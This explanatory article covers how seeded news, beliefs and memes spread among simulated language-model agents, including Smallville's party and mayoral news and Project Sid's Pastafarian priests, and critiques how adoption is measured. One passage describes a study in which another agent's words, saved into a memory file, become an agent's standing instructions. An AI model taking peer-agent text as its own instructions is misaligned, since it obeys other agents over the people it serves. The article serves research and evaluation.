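# How seeded beliefs and memes spread in simulated societies of language-model agents

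## What it means for an idea to spread among language-model agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that could plausibly follow it. A language-model agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. On each pass, the software gives the model its instructions and a description of the situation, the model writes what to say or do next, and the software carries this out. Since about 2023, researchers have placed groups of these agents, from a handful to several hundred, in shared simulated worlds, planted an idea in one or a few of them, and recorded which of the others took it up. The idea can be a piece of news, a political claim, a religion or a slogan.

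Most of the vocabulary for describing how ideas spread among language-model agents comes from studies of how rumours and habits spread among people. It fits agents imperfectly, because an agent remembers differently from a person and other agents' words can reach it only in certain ways.

### What an agent remembers and how others reach it

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, describe an agent as having three components: a fixed persona, a changing memory and the underlying model. The persona usually sits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation. The model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent's memory of yesterday is text that the software saved and put back into the context, which is the text the model reads before it writes.

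The context has limited room, so only some of an agent's records can go into it. For Smallville, a simulated village of 25 agents, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, kept a full diary of each agent's experiences and scored the entries whenever the agent had to act. The score is the sum of recency (which fades by half a percent for each game hour since the entry was last retrieved), importance (a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the entry is new) and relevance to the present situation. The highest-scoring entries that fit go into the context. A remark can therefore stay in an agent's records for days without affecting its behavior, because other entries score higher. Park and colleagues also caution that describing agents as doing things is shorthand and implies no human-like agency, which applies equally to saying that an agent "hears" or "believes" something.

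Other agents also influence a model through its context. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) points out that a model reads a single sequence of text, so every multi-agent system works by pasting some agents' output into another's context. Systems differ in when they paste this output and in what form.

An idea spreads most directly through conversation, where one agent's words enter another's context. It can also spread through a shared feed, where an agent may see the posts themselves or only a tally of support. In the experiments in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026), the prompt shows a post and states how many of the accounts an agent follows support it.

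Ideas spread most slowly through files. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose context the software wipes between sessions. These agents keep information in files, including one for notes and one that the software inserts into the system prompt. If a conversation leads an agent to write another agent's words into the second file, it receives them as its own standing instructions at the next session.

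### From hearing an idea to passing it on

In a hypothetical town where agents deliver the post, an experimenter adds to the instructions of one courier, Ada, that the bridge is unsafe and everyone should cross by the ford. Ada is the seed, though researchers also use the word for the planted idea. To spread through another courier, the idea normally has to go through four steps. Exposure occurs each time an agent hears or reads the idea from another agent. Storage means that some version of the idea enters the agent's memory. Adoption means that the agent takes up the idea, as judged by a stated test, which here is whether it starts using the ford. Onward transmission means that the agent communicates the idea to somebody else.

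Ada tells four couriers, and each stops at a different place:

- Ben hears the warning. The software then boils the conversation down to a two-line summary, and the bridge is not in it.
- Cleo has a note in memory reading "Ada says the bridge is unsafe". The next morning its instructions call for the shortest route, and it takes the bridge.
- Dov switches to the ford for good and never mentions the matter to anyone.
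- Eli tells every courier it meets that Ada has an odd notion about the bridge, and goes on crossing it.

Eli passed the idea on without adopting it, and a courier who hears it from Eli may well start using the ford. So agents don't always go through the steps in order, and the number who talk about an idea can differ from the number who act on it.

Exposure is usually easy to log, because the software has a record of everything it puts into a context, but influence is harder to log. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that researchers can tell from the code what information an agent receives but not what information it uses. Liu and colleagues build the distinction into a mathematical model with two networks. One records who has seen whose messages. The other records who shifts whose beliefs, and it can only contain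 links that are also in the first.

One way to estimate influence from exposure is to give each source a score (how much the reader sees of it, multiplied by its standing in the network), raise the scores to the power 1/β, and rescale them to sum to one. The number β measures how widely the reader's attention spreads. For example, if three sources score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they have 60%, 30% and 10% of the influence when β is 1. When β is 0.25, the top source has about 94% and the weakest almost none, although the reader has seen the same messages. Whether real agents weigh their sources this way has to be tested, but the example shows that a log of what an agent has seen isn't enough to determine how much each source influenced it.

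### One contact or several

Suppose five agents, A to E, are in a row, each able to talk only to its immediate neighbours, and A is the seed. The contagion is simple if one exposure can be enough for adoption. A wins over B, B wins over C, and so on until the idea reaches E in four steps. A chain of adoptions that starts from the seed and passes from agent to agent is called a cascade. Even under simple contagion, a cascade along a row breaks easily. If each contact succeeds four times out of five, all four links hold in only about 41% of runs (0.8⁴).

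Contagion is complex when adoption usually needs reinforcement from several peers. Suppose agents A to E form a row, each talks only to its immediate neighbors, and each adopts an idea only after two of its contacts have. If only A is seeded, the idea never spreads beyond A, however often A repeats it, because B has only one contact who has adopted it. If each agent also talks to those two places away, and both A and B are seeded, C hears the idea from A and B, D then hears it from B and C, and E from C and D, so the whole row adopts it.

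Complex contagion needs repeated reinforcement, so researchers are interested in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts also know each other and this overlap supplies the reinforcement. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tests the effect of clustering on agents by giving each one four contacts and varying only whether the connections form a clustered or a random network.

Whether agents share an idea after two of their contacts have shared it, or after half of them have, can change how far it spreads. In the toy row, B has only two contacts, so A alone is half of them. Under a rule of one half, the idea therefore spreads all the way to E without any extra ties. For this reason, Baumann and Starnini measure the probability of sharing as a function of both how many contacts an agent has and how many of them have shared. They also set out a condition due to Watts, a theorist of cascades. Where most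 agents have few contacts, a handful of seeds can set off a large cascade only if agents will often share after seeing just one contact do so.

An adoption curve plots the probability that an agent adopts an idea against the number of its peers who already hold it. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises such curves by a threshold, the number of peers out of ten at which the probability crosses one half.

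Adoption can rise with the number of exposures even without complex contagion. If each exposure has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of having adopted is 20% after one exposure, 36% after two and about 49% after three, even though any single exposure could have been enough. The shape of the curve differs between the two cases, because here each further exposure adds less than the one before, whereas complex contagion produces a curve that stays low at first and then climbs steeply.

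### Influence or common cause

Suppose the experimenter returns to the postal town and finds all the couriers using the ford. Ada's warning may have persuaded them. But every courier's instructions may also have mentioned a week of heavy rain, and each copy of the model may have drawn the same conclusion without hearing the warning. The mention of rain would then be a common cause, which is something that makes agents say or do the same thing without any of them influencing the others.

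*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two problems that make contagion hard to identify in human networks, homophily and environmental confounding. Homophily is the tendency of people who are already alike to form ties. In the paper's example, Pat and Lee become friends because both were recently injured. Both then change weight because of their injuries, which makes it look as if one friend's weight change caused the other's. Environmental confounding arises when connected people also share surroundings that affect them both. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that observational data generally cannot distinguish homophily, contagion and the effect of people's own traits without strong assumptions.

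Agents make this worse, because a population running on one model is far more alike than any group of friends. If a model gives a particular answer 95 times in 100, five copies that never communicate will all give it in about 77% of trials. Identical inputs can add agreement beyond what this shared tendency produces. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) provides a way to look for this extra agreement by giving the four agents in a group identical prompts and comparing how often they are unanimous with how often they would be if they chose independently.

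Shared training can also lead agents to express the same idea. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in their critical review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, warn that a model may reproduce events it read about in training, which the researcher then mistakes for results of the simulation. This concern is most serious when the planted idea already exists outside the simulation. When agents belong to people, as on the social network Moltbook, an owner's instruction can also produce a post that looks like the result of another agent's persuasion.

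Several kinds of evidence would help, and none of them is watertight.

The most useful control is a run without the seed. If four couriers in five use the ford when Ada carries the warning and four in five use it when she does not, the warning does not explain their choice. Models' output varies between runs, so each condition needs repeating. A similar control keeps the agents but prevents them from seeing each other's output. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares how popular songs become when agents see earlier recommendations with how popular they are when agents judge alone. *LLMs Trust Their Own* scripts all the peers, leaving one live model per trial. Any difference between conditions then comes from what the researcher changed, but the design excludes mutual influence among agents.

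The timing of exposure can rule out influence. An agent that used the ford before anyone mentioned it did not learn to do so from another agent. Adopting an idea after hearing it is weak evidence of influence, because in a talkative population almost every agent hears the idea early, so almost every adoption follows exposure, whatever caused the adoption.

If the network was recorded, researchers can randomly reassign its connections many times and compare the real network with the shuffled ones. In each, they count how often an adopter has a neighbour who adopted earlier. If the count is no higher in the real network, there is no sign that the idea travelled along its links. A higher count is still ambiguous, because homophily would also produce it. Researchers can remove homophily by assigning connections at random before the run, which is easy with agents but mostly impossible in studies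 of human friendship.

Mixing agents that run on different models provides a further check. If agents on one model never use a phrase on their own but start using it after contact with agents on another, a shared model cannot be the reason. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixes models this way in naming games, where agents have to agree on a name for something. However, models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so mixing them only partly rules out a common cause.

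### What counts as adopting

All of this requires a way to tell whether an agent has adopted the idea. Studies use four main tests, and an agent can pass any of them without believing the idea.

In an interview, the researcher asks agents directly about the idea. Park and colleagues questioned every villager at the end of the simulation. To guard against invented answers, they searched the memory of each agent that answered "yes" for the conversation that had supplied the information. Even a confirmed "yes" shows only knowledge, not belief or intention, since an agent can know about a party and have no plan to go. An interview can also miss knowledge if the retrieval step fails to bring up the relevant memory, and a question that names the idea may prompt the answer. In some of their experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues instead used indirect questions, asking for advice on a practical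 matter where an agent holding the planted ideology would be likely to show it.

A keyword test searches what agents say for words associated with an idea. *Project Sid* (2024), a simulation of 500 agents in the video game Minecraft, treats the use of certain words as "a proxy for religious conversion". The method is easy to run and works on any transcript, but agents also use the keywords when they mock, deny or neutrally report a belief. *Project Sid*'s scoring rule lets agents change from unconverted to convert but never back, so the number of converts cannot fall, whatever the agents later say.

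Baumann and Starnini instruct the model to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, then ask it to answer YES or NO to sharing a post. A YES therefore reflects a judgement about what will attract attention at least as much as agreement with the post. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation* comes closer to measuring belief by asking the agent to ADOPT or DECLINE a claim that some of its peers have accepted as true. However, a one-word answer to a single prompt does not show whether the agent would act on the claim or give the same answer an hour later.

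One way to measure whether an idea has spread is to grade the notes that agents write for themselves. In the coding-team experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents are warned that they are about to lose their context and get a last turn to save what matters. A second language model then grades the notes from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as adoption. For one planted cause, the welfare of whales, an agent that merely relays a story it heard gets a 1, and only independent advocacy gets a 3. Papadopoulos and colleagues had also tried grading the transcripts, but agents sometimes wrote messages as if they had adopted the idea when they hadn't. They had tried questioning the agents afterwards too, but the questions confused some models.

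Notes can still mislead. In one of their transcripts from a different set-up, an agent records the planted instructions in its memory, but as a security incident. A count based on notes also misses any agent that acts on an idea without writing it down.

The choice of test can change both how many agents count as adopters and which ones. When asked whether they have heard that the bridge is unsafe, three of the four couriers, Cleo, Dov and Eli, say yes. A search of their conversations for the warning finds only Eli, who thinks it is nonsense. A strict reading of the memory notes finds Dov, provided Dov wrote down why it changed its route.

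## A party and an election in a village of 25 agents

Most later work on how ideas spread among language-model agents builds on Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues released in April 2023. It is styled after the video game *The Sims*, with houses, a college, shops, a park, a bar and a café. Its 25 agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, because GPT-4 was still invitation-only. The simulation covered two game days, took several real days to run and cost thousands of dollars in model fees.

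Park and colleagues mainly wanted to create believable characters, and studied how news spread as a side question. In their main test, 100 people ranked the agents' interview answers by how believable they were. The researchers also planted two pieces of news, a party and a candidacy for mayor, and counted the agents who had heard of them two days later. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, calls the party counts the most-cited numbers in the area.

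### How a remark gets from one conversation to another

Each agent begins with a one-paragraph biography, which the software splits into separate memories. These are the first entries in the agent's log, which Park and colleagues call the memory stream. The log also contains the agent's plans and its "reflections", general conclusions that the model draws from recent entries two or three times a day.

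Park and colleagues give a small example of retelling. One morning the student Eddy Lin tells its father, John, that it is having fun writing a piece of music for a class and that the piece is due this week. A little later Eddy's mother, Mei, asks John whether Eddy has left. John mentions the composition, and when Mei asks to hear more, he says that Eddy is enjoying it but doesn't mention the deadline.

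Behind this exchange are several calls to the model:

1. The conversation with Eddy enters John's memory stream.
2. When John meets Mei, the software searches the stream for John's relationship with Mei and for whatever Mei is doing. The model uses a summary of the results to decide whether John should speak, and what to say first.
3. Mei's question about Eddy sets off another search, which brings up the morning's conversation.
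4. The model writes John's reply from a summary of those memories and the dialogue so far.
5. The reply enters Mei's memory stream, from which Mei can repeat it to somebody else.

The search ranks entries by the retrieval score described earlier, which is the sum of relevance, recency and importance. The software computes relevance by comparing numerical representations of the entry and the query. It rescales each of the three values before adding them, so that the lowest entry gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

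Suppose the shopkeeper agent Tom has only three memories. It heard six hours ago that Sam is running for mayor (importance 6), restocked a shelf an hour ago (importance 1), and quarrelled with a friend thirty hours ago (importance 8). These numbers and the similarities used to calculate the relevance column are invented.

| Tom's memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance to the election | Score when the talk is of the election | Score when the talk is of the shop |
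|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam is running for mayor | 0.82 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.53 | 1.53 |
| Restocking a shelf | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| Quarrel with a friend | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If only one memory fits into the prompt, Tom can pass on the news in a conversation about the election but not in one about the shop. Real prompts hold more than one memory, but real memory streams are also far longer. Recency is measured from the last retrieval, so each time Tom talks about the candidacy, that memory becomes easier to retrieve for the next conversation. News that agents already discuss therefore has an advantage over news that they heard once and didn't discuss.

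The agents' biographies also affect what they talk about. In John's biography, he and Tom like to discuss local politics, which makes an election an easy subject for them. Park and colleagues give a conversation between John and Tom as an example of diffusion, but both had already heard the news, Tom directly from Sam and John from another source.

### Two seeds, two days

At the start of the simulation, only Isabella Rodriguez, who owns Hobbs Cafe, knew about a Valentine's Day party there, and only Sam Moore knew he was running for mayor. At the end, Park and colleagues asked all 25 agents whether they knew about the party and who was running for mayor. They also searched the agents' memories, a stricter test than counting keywords, and found a source conversation for every agent that knew.

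Eight agents (32%) knew of Sam's candidacy, including Sam, and thirteen (52%) knew of the party, including Isabella. One version of the paper gives twelve (48%) for the party, which matches the number who heard about it from someone else.

Interviews can miss knowledge. In Smallville, the painter Rajiv Patel had heard about Sam, but when asked in the separate believability interviews, it said it had not been following the election closely. More agents could therefore have been exposed than were counted.

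Park and colleagues also asked every agent about every other agent, and counted a tie where two agents each knew of the other. Six of the 453 answers about other agents were made up. The network's density, meaning the share of possible pairs with a tie, rose from 0.167 to 0.74 by the end. That is an increase from about 50 to about 222 of the 300 possible pairs, or from 4 ties per agent to nearly 18. Yet about half the village had not heard of the party and two thirds had not heard of the candidacy, so many agents became acquainted without passing on either piece of news.

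Five of the twelve agents who had heard about the party came to it. Park and colleagues had also made two of the five, Maria and Klaus, more likely to come by writing into Maria's biography that she had a crush on Klaus, and Maria invited him along. Of the seven who stayed away, three told the interviewers that they had other commitments. Rajiv, for example, was preparing for a show. The other four remembered the party and expressed interest in it but had not planned to go that day.

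### Fitting a curve to two points

It is tempting to turn these counts into growth rates. Park and colleagues did not do so, and the following arithmetic is not theirs. The usual model for something that spreads by contact in a closed population is logistic growth:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/25)

Here x is the number of agents who know and r is the growth rate. The news spreads fastest when many agents know it and many don't. Under this model the odds of knowing, x/(25 − x), multiply by the same factor each day. For the party the odds rose from 1:24 to 13:12, a 26-fold rise in two days, so r = ln(26)/2 ≈ 1.6 per day. For the candidacy they rose from 1:24 to 8:17, an 11.3-fold rise, so r ≈ 1.2 per day.

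A logistic curve fits any two such endpoints exactly, but so do other curves. Suppose that only Isabella ever mentions the party, and that Isabella reaches a constant fraction of the agents who don't yet know each day. The number who don't know then halves over the two days, from 24 to 12, which matches the data equally well.

| Agents who know of the party | After day 1 | After day 2 | After day 3 |
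|---|---|---|---|
| Every informed agent passes it on (logistic) | 4 | 13 | 21 |
| Only Isabella tells anyone | 8 | 13 | 16 to 17 |

The first row describes a cascade, and the second describes one host inviting guests. A count at the end of the first day, or a count of agents who heard from someone other than Isabella, would have helped to distinguish them. Even with those counts, the rates would come from a single run, which can't show how much results usually vary between runs. One fewer informed agent would lower the party's rate from 1.63 to 1.55.

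### Why the party may have travelled further

Isabella's seed gave her a reason to tell people, since a party needs guests. Liu, Tang and colleagues, who edit the agents' backgrounds for their own experiments, quote her background text. It describes her as someone who "loves to make people feel welcome" and is planning the party with her customers. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024), which reuses the village to test a cheaper design, describes a plan to invite as many people as possible. So the seed came close to including an instruction to spread the news. Isabella spent the day before the party inviting guests and asked Maria to help decorate. As a candidate, Sam also had a motive to talk, but his candidacy had no guest list and no date two days away.

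Isabella also worked in a café, where customers come in one after another.

The number of people Isabella and Sam each knew does not explain the difference. *Infected Smallville* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reran the village and published a table of who knows whom at the start, in which Isabella has nine acquaintances and Sam has ten. But a count from the table shows that 38 of the 45 possible pairs among Sam's acquaintances know each other, against 8 of the 36 among Isabella's. Sam's acquaintances are mostly from one neighbourhood, while Isabella's are scattered among students, artists and regulars at the café. Everyone in the village is within two steps of Isabella, but four agents are further than that from Sam.

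Simple contagion spreads more easily through scattered contacts, because in a tight circle much of the talk goes to agents who have already heard. News of a party is a very simple contagion, so the shape of the network could account for some of the gap between 13 and 8. How much is hard to say, because the two cases differed in seed, personality, workplace and network all at once. Giving Sam the party and Isabella the candidacy would begin to separate the effect of the message from that of the messenger, but Choi and colleagues left the party with Isabella.

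### What happened to the news on the way

The interviews turned up several errors. Isabella correctly confirmed that Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had not discussed. Tom's answer about the party is hard to label "yes" or "no". He was not sure there was a party, but remembered intending to discuss the election with Isabella at it. The memory search had retrieved that intention but not the memory of hearing about the party.

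The model's training also causes errors. For example, Yuriko described its neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*, a book by the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

All three errors arose when an agent answered a question, so they don't show that a false detail spread, though the design would let one spread. If Isabella had mentioned the announcement to a customer, the customer would have remembered it as something Isabella said, and a researcher looking for the supporting conversation would have found it. The check, which catches agents who invent what they heard, would therefore miss agents who accurately repeat another agent's invention. A later section covers how stories change over many retellings.

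### What one run can show

Smallville had no comparison run in which Isabella planned no party. Even so, there is good evidence for the narrow claim that news travelled between agents. A dozen copies of a model would not all independently come up with a party at the same café at the same hour, and Park and colleagues traced each "yes" to a conversation. The agents' shared model is therefore a much weaker explanation here than it is for a popular opinion or a religion.

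Hobbs Cafe has regular customers, so some of the five agents who attended the party might have been there at five o'clock anyway. Without a comparison run that has no party, we can't tell how many of them came because of the invitation.

The run also provides little evidence about belief. Nobody had to be persuaded that Isabella was holding a party. The candidacy was a better test, because an agent could know about it without supporting Sam, but Park and colleagues measured only knowledge. Their examples suggest that opinions were unstable. Tom told Isabella that it disliked Sam and thought Sam was out of touch, but told John that Sam would get a lot of support. John told a user posing as a reporter that John, Tom and Yuriko had all agreed to vote for Sam. If these exchanges come from the same run, the news of the candidacy stayed accurate as it spread, while the reports of what agents thought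 about it contradicted each other.

One anecdote does look like persuasion. Other agents kept suggesting additions to the party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and Isabella rarely refused. Later, when asked about English literature, Isabella claimed to be very interested in it. Park and colleagues think that other agents' interests had shaped Isabella's own, but they also suspect that training the model to follow instructions made all the agents too agreeable. An agreeable model might well claim an interest in literature when asked, even without those suggestions. They could have tested this by asking the same question of a copy of Isabella with no memory of those conversations.

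*Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) treats the experiment as a proof of concept and says that simulations of this kind lack robust sensitivity analysis, meaning tests of how much the results change when the set-up does. The criticism seems fair, though two later studies include some of these tests.

### Running the village again

Choi and colleagues rebuilt Smallville in 2025 on a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, and made the agents reason step by step before most decisions. To decide whether an agent starts a conversation, the model now gives a score from 0 to 10, which the software turns into a probability. This replaced the original yes-or-no answer, which they found overly sensitive to small changes in wording. They measured spread by inspecting the agents' memories five minutes before the party, so the count includes agents who had heard the news but might not recall it in an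 interview.

They ran the first day three times and split each run into two branches at midnight. In one branch, every agent read an article about a dangerous outbreak of swine flu before planning the next day. The agents in the other branch read no article.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the party, no article | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| Knew of the party, swine flu article | 13 | 8 | 11 |
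| Came to the café, no article | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Came to the café, swine flu article | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Without the article, knowledge of the party reached almost exactly its 2023 level, even though the model was different and the prompts had been rewritten. This is good evidence that the original count was not a fluke, but weaker evidence of a general rate of spread, because the village, the characters and the host were the same. The same five agents (Ayesha, Giorgio, Klaus, Maria and Sam) also came to the party in all three runs. The biographies and the map may determine much of the outcome before any agent speaks.

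In the second run, the two branches shared everything up to midnight. Only eight agents in the flu branch ever learned of the party, so at most eight knew by midnight. At least four of the twelve who knew in the other branch must therefore have heard on the day of the party.

The first run shows most clearly the difference between knowing about the party and attending it. Thirteen agents knew of the party in both branches, but eight attended in one branch and only one attended in the other. In the second and third runs Isabella postponed the party, so low attendance there reflects her decision as well as the guests'. Two agents in the second run were at the café for other reasons, which is why attendance needs a comparison. In an extra branch of the first run, Choi and colleagues replaced the flu article with a similar one about diabetes. Thirteen agents knew of the party and seven attended,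 so reading bad health news alone did not keep them away.

The software gave the flu news to every agent, so the news did not need to spread from one agent to another. It came with an added line that some neighbours had seemed unwell. The planning prompt included an instruction to consider how the news might change the agent's behaviour. The agents all became cautious together because they had all received the same text.

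Itkin instead tested how the network affected the spread, using an imitation of the village that needed little computation. He asked the model DeepSeek when an agent would pass on the invitation and when it would attend, fitted a simple formula to each set of answers, and ran the formulas on artificial networks of 25 agents. With about six acquaintances each, the news reached 11.4 agents on average and 4.5 attended, close to the published 13 and 5. The news reached about 7 agents when each had four acquaintances, about 19 when each had ten, and all 25 when every informed agent could talk to everyone.

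Itkin chose six acquaintances per agent as a plausible number because he did not have the village's actual network. Park and colleagues' starting density of 0.167 implies four, and at four the imitation falls well short of 13. The table in *Infected Smallville* implies between seven and eight, perhaps because it uses a looser definition of knowing someone. Neither figure holds for long, because agents in the original run kept making new acquaintances throughout the two days. Predicting how far Isabella's invitation would spread would therefore require predicting which agents would meet.

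## A parody religion among 500 agents in Minecraft

*Project Sid*, a technical report by the start-up Altera, describes a much larger world than Smallville, set in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather blocks, craft tools and talk by text chat. Altera put 500 agents on one map for two and a half hours and instructed 20 of them to spread Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose followers profess to worship a Flying Spaghetti Monster. Altera also looked for themes that became popular without being seeded. In a separate, smaller experiment, it tested whether three agents with strong views on tax could change how others voted and how much tax they paid.

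The religion made the headlines, but the tax experiment is better evidence that agents influenced each other, because Altera repeated it and ran controls.

### How the agents decide what to say

Each of Altera's agents has ten modules, including ones for memory, speech, goals and physical actions. The modules run at the same time, so an agent can react to a threat while a slower module is still planning. Many of them call a language model, each with its own prompt, and all of them read and write a shared record of the agent's state.

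The drawback is that modules can contradict each other. In one of Altera's examples, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's speech module replies "Sure thing!", but the action module sends Abby off exploring, and Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe it doesn't have. Altera addresses this with a module called the Cognitive Controller, which receives a filtered summary of the agent's state and makes the main decisions. The other modules, including speech, work from those decisions.

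The filter also determines which things an agent hears can affect its decisions. Altera notes that designers can make agents highly sociable by always letting social information through. Altera's chief executive, Robert Yang, told Mitchell (2025), in *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, that the company prompts its agents to be pro-social. These agents may adopt each other's ideas more readily than agents that use the same language model without such prompting.

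Even with the Cognitive Controller, an agent's speech doesn't always match its intentions. According to Altera's launch post, *What is Project Sid?*, the conversation modules tie speech to intentions in some contexts and let agents chat about ideas "detached from reality" in others. The religion experiment measured conversion entirely from speech.

### Twenty priests in one town

The map measured 1,000 by 1,200 blocks and had six circular towns, each with a radius of 50 blocks. Thirty-three agents started in each town and another 302 in the countryside, so the towns were about 16 times as densely populated as the countryside at the start. Every agent's memory listed the towns and their locations, and agents often moved from one to another. A language model generated the ordinary agents' names and personalities. Nona, for example, was laid-back and avoided work.

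The 20 priests all started in a town called Meadowbrook. The starting numbers add up to 500 only if the priests are counted among the town's 33 agents, which would make them three fifths of its population. An ordinary agent there could therefore hear the message from several priests within minutes, and complex contagion requires exposure to several sources. An agent in the countryside was more likely to meet one priest at a time.

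Altera published the settings of one priest, Norman, who has four traits. Norman is a passionate Pastafarian who seeks converts, can't help inviting others to the church, is determined to reach as many agents as possible, and is good at presenting other agents' interests as reasons to join. These traits give Norman nothing to do except spread the religion, whereas Isabella in Smallville had a café to run as well as a party to plan.

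The instruction to reframe makes it harder to say what spread. A priest who follows it will present the church to a cook through recipes and to a musician as a chance to perform, even though Altera calls Pastafarianism a "fixed doctrine", in contrast to the open-ended themes that agents came up with themselves. A language model that summarized the agents' activity for Altera described the church as a humorous way to build community through pasta-themed gatherings. Some agents may have been interested in the gatherings but not in the church.

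Pastafarianism also existed long before the experiment, so the language model's training data almost certainly described it. An agent that heard only the name could fill in the beliefs by itself. With a religion invented for the experiment, researchers could have traced which beliefs agents had learned from the priests.

### What counted as a conversion

Altera searched the chat for keywords. An agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" became a direct convert, and one that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" became an indirect convert. An indirect convert could later become a direct one, but no convert could return to a lower level or become unconverted. The following remarks are invented.

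| Remark | Status under Altera's rule |
|---|---|
| "I have joined the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster." | Direct convert |
| "Please stop telling me about the Spaghetti Monster." | Direct convert |
| "Who wants spaghetti tonight?" | Indirect convert |
| "I share Norman's faith now." | Unconverted |

Altera reports that the numbers of both kinds of convert rose steadily and had not levelled off after two hours. It plots the counts as curves but gives no totals in the text. It also reports that some agents used the direct keywords frequently once they had started, which is harder to explain as a single polite reply.

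However, this scoring rule would produce steady growth even if the religion had no lasting effect on anyone. Suppose that in any ten-minute period, each of the 480 other agents has a 2% chance of using one of the keywords, perhaps because a priest has just spoken to it, and that it then forgets the religion. About ten agents use the keywords in every period, yet the number of converts under Altera's rule rises to about 55 after one hour, 103 after two and 125 at the end of the run, with little sign of levelling off. Counting the agents that used the keywords in each period would show whether interest was growing. Altera had the data for this, because it logged every such remark with its time.

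Polite agreement is a particular worry with these agents. BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* reports that groups in Project Sid sometimes fell into endless loops of agreement, and that the company had to add mechanisms to break the loops. If a priest invites an agreeable agent to honour the Spaghetti Monster and the agent repeats the phrase while thanking the priest, it counts as a direct convert from then on.

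Altera didn't run the same world without priests for comparison. This matters less for the direct keywords, because an agent looking for wood and iron has little reason to bring up Pastafarianism on its own, so most direct converts had probably heard the word from a priest or another agent. But agents planning a meal or a party might say "pasta" or "spaghetti" anyway, so the number of indirect converts means little without that comparison.

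The results also come from a single run. Yang told Mitchell that when the company restarted its worlds from the same point, they turned out "pretty different". Altera has not published other runs of the 500-agent experiment, so it is unclear whether the religion usually spreads this far or sometimes stays in Meadowbrook.

### How far the religion travelled, and who carried it

The religion's area of influence grew as priests and converts walked to other towns. Altera measured this as the total area within earshot of at least one convert.

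This area can grow without any new converts. Two converts standing together cover barely more ground than one, but the area roughly doubles if they walk off in opposite directions. Agents can't lose their convert status, so an agent that once asked a priest to leave it alone also carries a zone wherever it goes.

The date of each town's first local convert would be more informative. According to the coordinates in the agents' memories, Clearwater and Woodhaven are about 200 to 300 blocks from Meadowbrook, and Sunny Glade is more than 600 blocks away. If the religion spread by contact, the nearer towns should usually have had converts first.

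Altera also recorded which agents heard the keywords from which others. It labelled an agent's first exposure before conversion "critical" and all later exposures non-critical. Because the label depends only on timing, an agent that ignores four priests and converts after hearing a fifth still has its exposure to the first priest labelled critical. This method assumes simple contagion, so the resulting graph can't be used to test for it. A test would need an adoption curve that also covers the agents that never used the keywords.

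The same records could show whether converts recruited others or the priests made all the converts themselves. To reach the 480 other agents without help from converts, each of the 20 priests would have had to reach 24 agents in 150 minutes, or about one every six minutes. That would be hard on a large map but possible, so a high number of converts wouldn't prove that converts had passed the religion on. Altera describes both priests and converts as carrying the religion to other towns, but doesn't report what share of first exposures came from converts.

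### Themes that nobody planted

In the same run, Altera tracked what it calls cultural memes, themes that came up among the agents without any instruction to spread them. A language model condensed the agents' activity into 13 themes, including dance parties, talent shows, meditation circles, vintage fashion, pranks and the two pasta themes. Altera then counted how often keywords such as "eco" or "dance" occurred.

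Agents in the countryside produced significantly fewer memes per head than agents in towns. Within a town, several themes were popular at once and rose and fell at different times. Popular themes also differed between towns. Agents in Woodhaven talked a lot about ecology, while those in Clearwater were keen on pranks.

Altera gives conflicting accounts of where it found the memes. According to the results section of its report, a language model extracted them from conversations, but according to the methods section, the model summarised the agents' goals and Altera then searched each agent's history of goals for the keywords. The prompt in the appendix is for summarising an agent's intents, which fits the second account. The difference matters because agents hear each other's conversations but can't read each other's goals. If 40 agents each decided to plant trees and never mentioned it,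 a search of their goals would count 40 carriers of an eco meme that had never spread through conversation.

The last item on the list is "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", an error pattern in which agents rely too heavily on one resource. The prompt had told the summarising model that it was an expert on looping errors, so the model was likely to report one. Altera's method put the syndrome on the same list as the dance parties, but agents that run on the same software can get stuck on oak logs in the same way without any contact between them, and this common cause probably explains the syndrome.

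Altera concludes from the difference between town and countryside that memes need a threshold level of population density and social interaction. The data show only that a dense population had more memes than a sparse one, and comparing two levels of density can't establish whether a threshold exists or where it lies. Part of the difference may also arise because agents with nobody nearby talk less, and so use fewer keywords of any kind. Dividing the keyword count by the number of remarks, rather than the number of agents, would correct for this.

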